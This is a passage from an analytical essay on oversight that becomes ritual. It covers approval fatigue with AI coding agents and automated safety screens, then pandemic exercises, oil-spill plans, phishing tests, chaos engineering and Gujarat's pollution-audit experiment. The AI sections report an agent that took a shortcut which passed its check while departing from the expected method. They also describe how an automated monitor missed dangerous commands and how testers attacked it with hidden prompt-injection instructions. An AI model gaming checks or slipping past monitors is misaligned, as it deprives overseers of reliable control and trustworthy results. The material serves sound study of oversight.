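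This suggests that inattention depends at least partly on what people have to approve and when. But users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring to build the feature another way. The 39% shows that people read plans and have opinions about them. Anthropic's experiment included dangerous commands but no dangerous plans, so it's unclear how many of those people would have noticed a dangerous plan.

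Many users have also got rid of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts off. This leaves the programmer without protection, but anyone who looks at the settings can see that no person is checking each command.

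### Approving work that you no longer follow

Even an attentive approver may not know enough to refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent gradually makes people worse at it. As the agent takes over the work, its users get less practice and lose track of what is going on, so they are least prepared when they need to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

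One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user must authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Much of their evidence on agents comes from users' own reports and early studies, and the older research concerns other kinds of automation.

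Mitchell and colleagues also describe how approval fatigue might change the AI itself, though they don't claim to have observed this. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents partly by how seldom users object. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make later users even less careful. In Power's terms this would be colonization, because the demands of approval would reshape the work.

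*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives a more concrete picture from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Samir Passi co-wrote both works, so their agreement is not independent. Researchers in the laboratory were testing whether AI agents could do routine analysis. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly's data to represent the whole group.

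That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The lead researcher found the problem only when the team reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Even a careful approver would have signed off on the result if they had looked at nothing else. The same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with a different fly.

Checking an agent's steps is slow. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Their log ran to 7,230 words, and looking up the birthplaces would be quicker than reading the log.

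Passi and Singh argue that people can oversee an agent only if they know its limits, can see what it is doing, can control it, and can step in before a mistake does damage. In the products they observed, developers concentrated on letting people step in and paid less attention to helping them understand the agent's limits or see what it was doing, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. They call oversight "nominal" when a person has a button to press but no good basis for deciding when to press it. The organisation may still blame that person when something goes wrong.

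A better agent doesn't necessarily solve this, because people stop expecting mistakes as they become rarer. "Falling Asleep at the Wheel", by the Harvard researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, describes a field experiment with recruiters that tested what happens as the quality of AI assistance improves. His institute, the HBS AI Institute, concludes in *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* that a person and an AI working together may not improve in step with the AI's accuracy. A company that buys a more accurate tool should therefore measure the quality of the decisions its staff make with it, as well as the tool's accuracy.

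Some financial regulators have begun to doubt human sign-off too. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop. Accountability gives a bank's managers a reason to find a check that works, but they still have to work out which check that is. Accountability could also become a formality if the accountable manager knows as little about the system as the person clicking "approve".

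### Fewer decisions and better information

The most direct remedy is to ask for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together.

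Reviewing a batch suits work that the user can still undo, such as edits to a program that keeps its earlier versions. Deleting a database or leaking a password can't be undone, so those actions need a check beforehand. People can also sign off on a large batch without reading it, as happened with the Nimrod safety case. The rejected plans are encouraging but only indirect evidence that fewer, larger decisions would catch more hazards.

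Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to assume an agent will do what its plan says. In the fruit-fly task, however, the expected plan was sound but the agent departed from it during execution. Someone or something still has to compare the agent's actions with the plan.

The Singapore document would also let organisations relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is sensible in principle, but it requires a lot of evidence. If an agent completes 300 actions without a dangerous one, its true rate of dangerous actions could still be as high as 1%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, an organisation would need about 3,000 actions, all properly checked and none dangerous. Approvals by people who had stopped reading would not count as evidence. NASA's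 safety effort also weakened between its accidents because checks were relaxed when nothing had gone wrong.

Forcing people to slow down looks less promising. If the "approve" button had a countdown, programmers would probably just look at something else while they waited. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that in laboratory searches, a compulsory delay before answering did not eliminate the rare-target effect, and neither did showing people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Mixing known targets into the work did help, if they resembled the real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group had earlier found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but people then raised more false alarms.

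Approvers may do better with information that doesn't come from the agent. When Anthropic designed auto mode, it hid the agent's explanations from the automated check so that they couldn't lead it to a bad decision. The check receives only the user's requests and the actions the agent is trying to take. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the output of its tools made the check worse at spotting actions that went too far. Human approvers, however, often see a fluent explanation right next to the approval button. NASA's launch reviewers similarly relied on analysis from project groups that had already accepted the risk.

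In another task at the biology laboratory, the agent had to work out when a fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher checked the result by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which he knew should alternate as a fly walks. If they didn't, he could see within seconds that something had gone wrong, without reading the agent's account. The plot would not catch every error, because labels that were wrong by a single video frame could still look plausible.

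Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking approvers to write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and choosing approvers who don't benefit from saying yes. Both ideas make sense for a large payment or a change to a hospital's records, but they aren't practical a hundred times a day, so they depend on cutting the number of requests first.

### Who checks the automated screen

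Automated screening has the strongest results of any of these remedies. Auto mode's performance did not decline over a session as the testers' did. But it still missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and the testers refused only six of those. If human and automated mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have been expected to refuse about 16. Asking people to approve everything that the screen let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, and it would have brought back all the prompts.

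The two probably overlap because some dangerous commands look innocent to everyone. In most of the early misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it, a mistake that a hurried programmer could easily make too. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes, and Claude might overwrite the project's history.

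The user is still the fallback. Claude Code can return to manual approval if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. There may be few enough of these changes for people to read them properly, but Bainbridge's irony applies here too, because the reviewers will have had less practice by then.

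Outside testers are a better check on the screen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened auto mode in response. Apollo then tested auto mode on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. On that set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The hidden set matters because a developer can easily fix the examples it has been shown without fixing the underlying weakness.

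Another outside test had a more impressive result but is weaker evidence about the screen. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, using instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, such as web pages. None succeeded. But when the company tested Anthropic's latest models without auto mode or any other added safeguard, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to catch.

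These results also apply only to the versions that the companies tested. A new model may make different mistakes, and users may give it jobs that nobody had in mind when Anthropic tuned the screen. Someone therefore has to keep sampling the actions that the screen allows and reviewing them afterward, when no task is waiting to resume. A few hundred commands a month, chosen at random with extra weight on irreversible actions, would be few enough to read carefully. But few of them would be dangerous, so the reviewer would be looking for rare targets too.

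## Emergency exercises and plans that test little

People who guard against rare events get little practice at dealing with them. An emergency exercise gives them practice by staging the event, so a hospital can see how its staff cope with a power cut without waiting for a real one.

An exercise can reveal problems that nobody would find by reading the plan. A hospital may discover that it has too few battery-powered pumps, or that two managers each expect the other to decide when to move patients. It may also learn that its plan relies on a fuel supplier who has promised the same lorry to three other hospitals.

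A hospital's power-cut exercise can gradually reveal fewer problems through changes that each seem sensible. Managers announce the date so that no patient comes to harm, which lets someone charge the pumps the night before. The organisers write a script so that every department gets a turn, and each problem reaches the right person at a convenient moment. They choose a power cut the staff can handle, because a humiliating failure would put people off the next exercise and reflect badly on the organisers. Afterwards they may write an honest report, but the managers who receive it don't have to act on it.

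Even a heavily scripted exercise can be useful, because people who have met before work together more easily in an emergency. But it does harm when someone takes a smooth exercise as proof that the hospital is ready.

### Plans written to reassure

People can put almost anything in a plan that nobody tests. The American sociologist Lee Clarke spent ten days in Alaska in July 1989, a few months after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled oil. Alyeska, which ran the Alaska pipeline for its owners, was responsible for the first response under its contingency plan, but some of the aircraft and chemicals it needed were in places such as Arizona.

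In an essay for the University of Chicago Press, Clarke recalls discovering in the Valdez public library that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. He told an interviewee that the plans "read like fantasy documents", and the phrase became central to his book *Mission Improbable*. He argues there that plans for events such as a reactor meltdown or a gigantic spill have no chance of working, but that they assure the public and the organisation itself that someone is in control. Such plans resemble the ceremonial procedures that Meyer and Rowan described, and they don't require anyone to lie.

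In 2010, while BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico was still leaking, the US House Energy and Commerce Committee asked five oil companies for their Gulf spill plans, each more than 500 pages long. It discussed them at a hearing that June, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010). The same contractor had written all five plans, and the subcommittee chairman estimated that they were 90% identical. Four discussed how to protect walruses, which have not lived in the Gulf for three million years. Three gave a telephone number for the same expert, who had died long before.

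BP claimed in its plan that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, but it could not cope when the well was leaking tens of thousands. The other companies made similar claims, although they relied on the same equipment contractor and the same store of chemicals in Mississippi. If an operator could not control a blowout on the seabed, BP's plan was to "assemble a team of technical experts". ExxonMobil's plan had the same sentence with the company's name changed.

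The companies had submitted these plans with their applications to drill, and the regulator approved every one, according to the Press Herald.

The hearing was a political event, and companies that drill in the same sea and hire the same contractor may well need much the same plan, so identical text doesn't by itself show that the plans were bad. The mention of walruses is better evidence, because it suggests that nobody who knew the Gulf had read the plans carefully. The most serious fault was the claimed capacity, which someone could have tested. *Contingency Planning*, an article on the lessons of the spill, points out that the rig held regular fire drills, which probably saved lives, while nobody seems to have run a full-scale test of the plans for the worst case. Nobody had the technology to seal a well a mile down, but such a test might have exposed that gap before BP started drilling.

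Clarke's label is easier to apply after a disaster than before one, and even a bad plan can contain something useful. A critic quoted in Grist's *The 7 dumbest things in BP's spill response plan* (2010) complained that BP's plan consisted largely of lists, phone numbers and blank forms, but a list of phone numbers is useful in an emergency if it is up to date.

### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus, a British rehearsal for a flu pandemic, found serious problems that the government then failed to fix. Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, health services, prisons and local emergency partnerships worked through the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic. In the scenario, the virus could infect half the population and would cause 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. The exercise centred on four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

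According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the organisers' main conclusion was that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. They also drew 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough. If hospitals freed beds by moving patients into care homes, the homes would need a great deal of support. Some participants relied on memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of using the plans.

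In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu, but nobody at the meeting mentioned that conclusion. The committee asked for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to continue the work, and never met again. The board's work plan left out three things the ministers had raised, including whether to keep non-essential workers at home. That August, the official in charge of emergency planning warned that the work lacked resources. The deadline slipped from early 2018 to early 2019. Officials then moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, and the board did not meet for a year. In June 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

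Ministers told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had also helped, because it brought in about 15,000 extra staff and taught the government more about its supply chains. The inquiry recorded those benefits but concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that hearing about the board had been "reassuring" because it meant there was a structure to get the work done. Clarke thinks fantasy documents reassure the public in the same way. Without the board, Hancock might have asked who was fixing the problems.

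The inquiry concluded that exercise reports had become "an end in themselves". Cygnus found real hazards and described them plainly, so it wasn't a ritual in the way the Nimrod safety case was. The work that followed was closer to a ritual, because it had a board, a work plan and progress updates but left most of the faults unfixed.

Acting on all 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus would not necessarily have prepared Britain for Covid-19. The exercise began in week seven of an imagined pandemic, too late for anyone to practise stopping the virus, and no British exercise before 2020 had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise held eight months before Cygnus, had come closer. Its scenario involved 50 cases of MERS, a deadly disease caused, like Covid-19, by a coronavirus. Its 12 actions included a plan to expand testing, a paper on how South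 Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak, and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned these actions to anyone. Officials partly carried out some of them, but never completed the paper on South Korea or the quarantine work.

Few outsiders knew enough to complain. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that would have had to carry out much of any response, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020. It did not learn that Alice had taken place until 2022.

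### Exercise Pegasus

The inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge its design. It wanted governments to publish a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan setting out who would do what. Publication lets councils, nurses and care homes ask why nothing has happened, although it doesn't force a minister to act.

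The government held its next big exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. It announced the dates of the three main days beforehand, as Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, shows. The scenario involved a new virus from a fictional island, and about 6,000 professionals took part in each phase.

In a debate recorded in Hansard (2026), the Conservative peer Baroness Finn objected that a real pandemic is relentless and exhausting, whereas Exercise Pegasus took place on separate days with breaks between them. The minister replied that exercises are partly meant to ensure that processes are in place and that people know each other. That is fair, since no government can take thousands of officials away from their work for months. But it means Pegasus was better suited to testing whether officials knew whom to call in the first week than whether they could still make good decisions in the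 tenth. Another peer, Lord Scriven, said that local emergency partnerships now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. If so, some of the benefit may not last until the next exercise.

The government used early findings from Pegasus in its new *Pandemic preparedness strategy* and promised the full report for winter 2026, more than a year after the last of the three main days. It planned a further phase on recovery for summer 2026, so the inquiry's three-month period arguably started only then. Even so, councils would have to wait a year for the full account of what went wrong in the opening phases.

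Outsiders can now at least follow the government's progress on the inquiry's recommendations through an online dashboard, which the Cabinet Office has published since November 2025 (*UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025)) and was still updating a year later. But an entry marked "complete" would not show that hospitals could now expand. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) called Britain's resilience plans largely out of date, because they cover one emergency at a time rather than several at once.

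### Fake phishing emails

Governments hold too few pandemic exercises for anyone to compare them statistically. But many employers run a small exercise on their whole staff every month by sending them fake phishing emails, which imitate real attempts to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Anyone who clicks the link in a fake email usually lands on a page of advice about how to spot phishing.

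Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. For eight months in 2023, every employee received one fake phishing email a month. Staff knew about the programme but not when the emails would come. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. Each of the other four groups got a different training page, with either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for, and either plain text or interactive questions.

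Training made very little difference. Across the study's ten emails, an average of about 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups, a gap of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. If an attacker, who may need only one click, sent a typical one of these emails to 20,000 people, training would cut clicks from roughly 2,750 to 2,400.

The effect was small partly because only people who clicked saw any training, and in a typical month only about one in ten people clicked. Even then, more than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed the training less than a quarter of the time. Those who finished the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

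The hospital also required a security course every year. Employees took it at different times, which let Ho and colleagues compare them, and those who had taken it recently did not click less. For every extra 30 days since the course, the odds of clicking changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% interval 0.996 to 1.000), which if anything slightly favours people who took it long ago. This comparison was not randomised, and it can't rule out a benefit that lasts for years. But earlier studies found that such knowledge fades within months, so a lasting benefit would be surprising.

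In a large company experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half of the participants were offered a training page after clicking on a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. Many older studies were more positive about phishing training, but they often took place in laboratories or had no untrained group for comparison. Different training might work better. A 2017 study listed in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) found that teaching people mindfulness techniques made them less susceptible to phishing than teaching them more rules.

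The hospital's exercise was good as a test, rather than as training. It was unannounced, reached everyone, and found that 56% of staff clicked at least once in eight months. This is probably more useful to the people who design the hospital's login system than to those who write the advice, because the system has to stay secure even when someone clicks.

The score from such a test is easy to manipulate, though. An email about Outlook passwords drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8%. A security manager who wanted to report a success could cut the failure rate by more than 90% by sending an easier email. There is no sign that anyone at UC San Diego did this. Ho and colleagues recommend comparing trained staff with an untrained group, which would reveal the manipulation, but few organisations have such a group.

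Employers also have reasons to continue the training whether or not it works. The US health department recommends annual training and monthly fake emails to medium and large healthcare organisations, and some organisations train their staff to satisfy regulators or insurers. A hospital that stopped might have to justify that decision after the next break-in, even if the training had never made much difference.

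### Breaking live systems on purpose

Some software companies test themselves by breaking the systems their customers are using, a practice called chaos engineering. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down randomly chosen servers. In larger exercises, the company simulates the loss of an entire region of Amazon's data centres, according to *Chaos Engineering* (2017), an article by its engineers.

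Before an experiment, the engineers define what normal service looks like and predict how the system will respond to the fault. They also prepare a way to undo the damage, according to a later review of the field, also titled *Chaos Engineering* (2024). Then they cause the fault and compare the result with their prediction. Netflix went on to automate much of this. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) describes a platform that slows one service down or makes it return errors, to see whether the whole system stays healthy.

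These tests avoid several of the weaknesses of a staged exercise. Nobody can prepare a particular server for a random shutdown, and because the tests involve real equipment and real customers, they can expose false assumptions about either. The findings are also harder to ignore. If losing one server stops people watching films, engineers have to fix the problem that day, whereas ministers could go years without acting on the lessons of Cygnus.

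The main benefit of a test may come from preparing for it. *Principles of Antifragile Software* (2014) argues that engineers who know servers will fail at random have to make recovery central to their designs, and that this improves the system more than the faults themselves do.

It is harder to show that these tests keep finding faults year after year. If Chaos Monkey stops finding any, engineers may have learned to build systems that survive all kinds of failure, or only the kind that Chaos Monkey causes. A clean audit is just as ambiguous. Netflix extended its tests from single servers to whole regions, which suggests that its engineers saw the need for harder tests. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) treats the industry's strong interest as a sign that the benefits justify the risks for some businesses. That is weak evidence,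 since audits of doubtful value have also spread widely. A company could easily turn its failure tests into a ritual by running them only on services that it knows will pass.

The risks include corrupted data, worse service and lost money, so the method suits systems that have spare capacity and can return to normal quickly. An oil company can't cause a blowout to test its spill plan, but it could order its contractor without warning to send out the promised ships, and then count how many arrive. A company that relies on being able to stop a misbehaving AI model could give the order on an ordinary day and time how long the model takes to stop. A meeting about the same emergency might settle who has the authority to give that order, but it wouldn't show whether the order works.

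## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most outside auditing, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the bill and decides whether to hire the same auditor next year. Yet unlike the Netflix engineers, who shut down servers because they want to know whether the system will survive, a factory that hires an auditor may not want to know exactly what comes out of its chimney, and may be even less keen for the regulator to find out.

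An auditor chosen and paid by the factory can lose a client by reporting a violation. This can affect the results even without bribery. Factories rehire the auditors who cause the least trouble, lenient auditors become known for their leniency, and strict ones lose work. The price of an audit also falls, because a factory that only wants a clean report has no reason to pay for careful measurements.

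Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite evidence of a similar problem in finance. Researchers compared the ratings of a credit agency paid by the companies it rates with those of an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Some psychologists doubt that an auditor who is closely involved with a client can be impartial even when trying to be. But in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. Even the modest proposal to make companies change auditors regularly failed when the US Congress tightened the rules for financial auditors in 2002, though three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported it.

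### Gujarat's audits before the experiment

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court because the government had not stopped factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The state's high court ordered outside audits of heavily polluting plants, in addition to the government's own inspections, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, helped fund the later experiment.) Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

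The court had thought about conflicts of interest. Each audit team needed four people with relevant technical qualifications, and the board had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. If the board found a report inaccurate, it could strike off the auditor and cancel the auditor's reports on other plants. These rules were sensible, but the plants still chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

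Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The board considered the audits too unreliable to use, so its reviews of them were little more than a formality. Manufacturers then asked the court to abolish the audits because the board never acted on them. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the board to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

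The invented pollution readings were fraudulent, but they deceived few of the people involved. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable. The audits continued because a plant that didn't submit one could lose its water and electricity.

### The experiment

The board agreed to test a different system. Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one.

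In the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges also did back-checks. They visited plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and independently repeated some of the auditor's readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a back-check, but not which ones would be chosen.

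In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some plants in the old system. They didn't warn the auditors, and they kept the results from the board. This let them measure how often the auditors were wrong, which almost no regulator knows about its own auditors.

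In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids and droplets in chimney gases. The back-checks found that 59% did, so the auditors caught at most about one in eight of these violations. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. A reading in that range makes a plant look legal but not improbably clean. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which is consistent with auditors writing down a safe number instead of measuring.

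Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. (The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 31 points.) The new system didn't end false reporting, since 39% of its particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. The 29% may not be exact for the old system as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose many of the plants for back-checks to cover auditors working in both systems.

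Those auditors provide some of the best evidence in the experiment. Nine audit firms worked in both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules, so the new system did not simply attract more honest or more skilful auditors. The result also suggests that auditors can avoid at least some bias, because these firms changed their reports when the incentives changed.

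Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.41. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an article from the economists' own research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%.

This result is less certain than the one about honesty. The interval barely excludes zero, and a few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a history of violations and their other readings were also high.

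The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The board's own records suggest that an honest report was a serious threat to the worst polluters, but that plants slightly over a limit had little to fear from one. When its inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity less than 10% of the time. For readings of more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time.

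Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, although they called these figures tentative.

Auditors predictably become more honest when their clients can't fire them, and Gujarat's old system was easy to improve. A regulator whose audits are only mediocre should expect a smaller drop in false reports than Gujarat's 80%. The experiment's more valuable finding is how bad the audits were even though Gujarat already had rules on certification, workload and rotation. Rotation, for example, did little good when a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another.

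### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment tested the new system as a package, so it can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund, the back-checks and the bonus. The sample had too few plants to test each part alone. Duflo and colleagues also argued that some of the parts would do little without the others. If a regulator only raised the fee, auditors could keep the extra money or hand it back to their clients. If it only added back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work. Random assignment alone would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the laboratory tests.

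The timing of changes in reported pollution gives some clues about what the individual parts did. In the new system, reported pollution fell from season to season during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. Nothing similar happened in the old system. Duflo and colleagues took the jump as a sign that the bonus made auditors more accurate, and the earlier decline as a sign that plants were cleaning up. But they had also shown each auditor how the new formula scored their first-year readings, so this feedback may also have improved accuracy. Some of the first-year decline could also have come from auditors relaxing, since the scheme specified no penalty for a bad back-check that year.

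A smaller analysis suggests that back-checks by themselves improved auditing. Auditors in the old system had no reason to expect them until the researchers began their secret round. After one of an audit firm's plants was back-checked, the firm's reports on other plants in the old system became more accurate. Duflo and colleagues called this evidence tentative, but it makes sense that auditors take more care once they learn that somebody may repeat their work.

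A regulator that wants the experiment's results would therefore be taking a risk by adopting only the easier parts.

### What Gujarat adopted

The leaders of Gujarat's board took that risk in 2012, when they approved the reforms, including back-checks by academic experts. They then needed the high court's permission, because the court had created the audits, and the new system did not start until early 2015. Since then, plants have paid a fixed price and software has assigned auditors at random, so neither the plant nor an official can choose one.

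The back-checks had still not started in 2019, according to 3ie. Officials were reviewing the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. One former official recalled that the board had adopted "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable" and kept the rest for later. None of the officials explained the decision, but 3ie suggested that the reason might have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of the existing auditors.

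The missing part would show whether the others are working. An official who reads an audit report can notice a missing page or an impossible number, but cannot tell a plausible invented reading from a real one. Power would see this as another case of checking the record instead of the work. The reform also lost its main supporter inside the board, Hardik Shah, one of the study's lead researchers and a senior administrator there until 2015.

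Random assignment may still have made the audits much more honest, since auditors can no longer attract clients by being lenient. But neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives any measurement of the audits' accuracy since 2015, so although Gujarat changed its rules, these sources don't show whether its auditors now report accurately. J-PAL's account still describes random assignment as current practice, although its last update, in September 2022, was about other programmes.

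Officials from two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the idea but changed nothing, and in 2019 plants there were still certifying their own compliance. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors and bar those with family or financial ties to the plant. But the rules also include audits assigned by a plant's owner among an auditor's duties, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't mention the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid. A legal critique, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, argues that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could also undermine the auditors' credibility.

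The national rules require a new agency to monitor the auditors' performance, which could include back-checks. In March 2026 the ministry gave this job to the National Productivity Council, a government body, which then announced that application forms for auditors would be available soon. The scheme is too new to judge by its results.

### More visits from inspectors

Instead of relying on hired auditors, a regulator could send its own inspectors more often. The Gujarat team tested this too. The researchers hired recently retired staff from the pollution board to make extra visits to a random half of a larger group of plants, which raised inspections from about two a year to about four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for 3ie, gives preliminary results. The board cited these plants for more violations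 and threatened more of them with closure, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. The researchers thought the visits had little effect because an inspection is still several steps away from a penalty.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the final analysis by the same four economists, found that the extra inspections had improved compliance only slightly. The main problem seemed to be where the inspectors went. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The extra visits were random, so they found fewer extreme violators. Using a model of the board's decisions, the economists estimated that inspections the board chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would.

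This doesn't contradict the case for assigning auditors at random, which stops a plant from picking a lenient one. Randomly choosing which plants to visit, however, ignores what experienced inspectors know about where the problems are, although some random visits are still useful for finding violators that nobody suspects.

The evidence isn't strong enough to conclude that better audits worked and extra inspections didn't. The estimate for audits is so uncertain that their true effect could be as small as that of inspections. A safer conclusion is that doubling the number of visits is a poor remedy when the regulator already knows about many of the violations and does little about them.

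Inspections have had better results elsewhere. California's workplace safety agency picked some employers in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Among the inspected employers, injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26% relative to the comparison group. They found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

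The California inspectors worked for the state, so employers could neither choose nor replace them. The study is therefore good evidence that an independent check can prevent harm, not just make paperwork more truthful. But it compares having an inspection with not having one, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the inspectors' independence. An inspector hired by the employer might also have spotted hazards such as an unguarded saw.

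The California and Gujarat studies may also have had different results because they tested different things. Gujarat's experiment added inspections at plants that already had about two a year, and the board often tolerated the violations it found. Inspections may do more good where they are rare and employers expect to have to fix whatever the inspector finds.

### Auditors in supply chains

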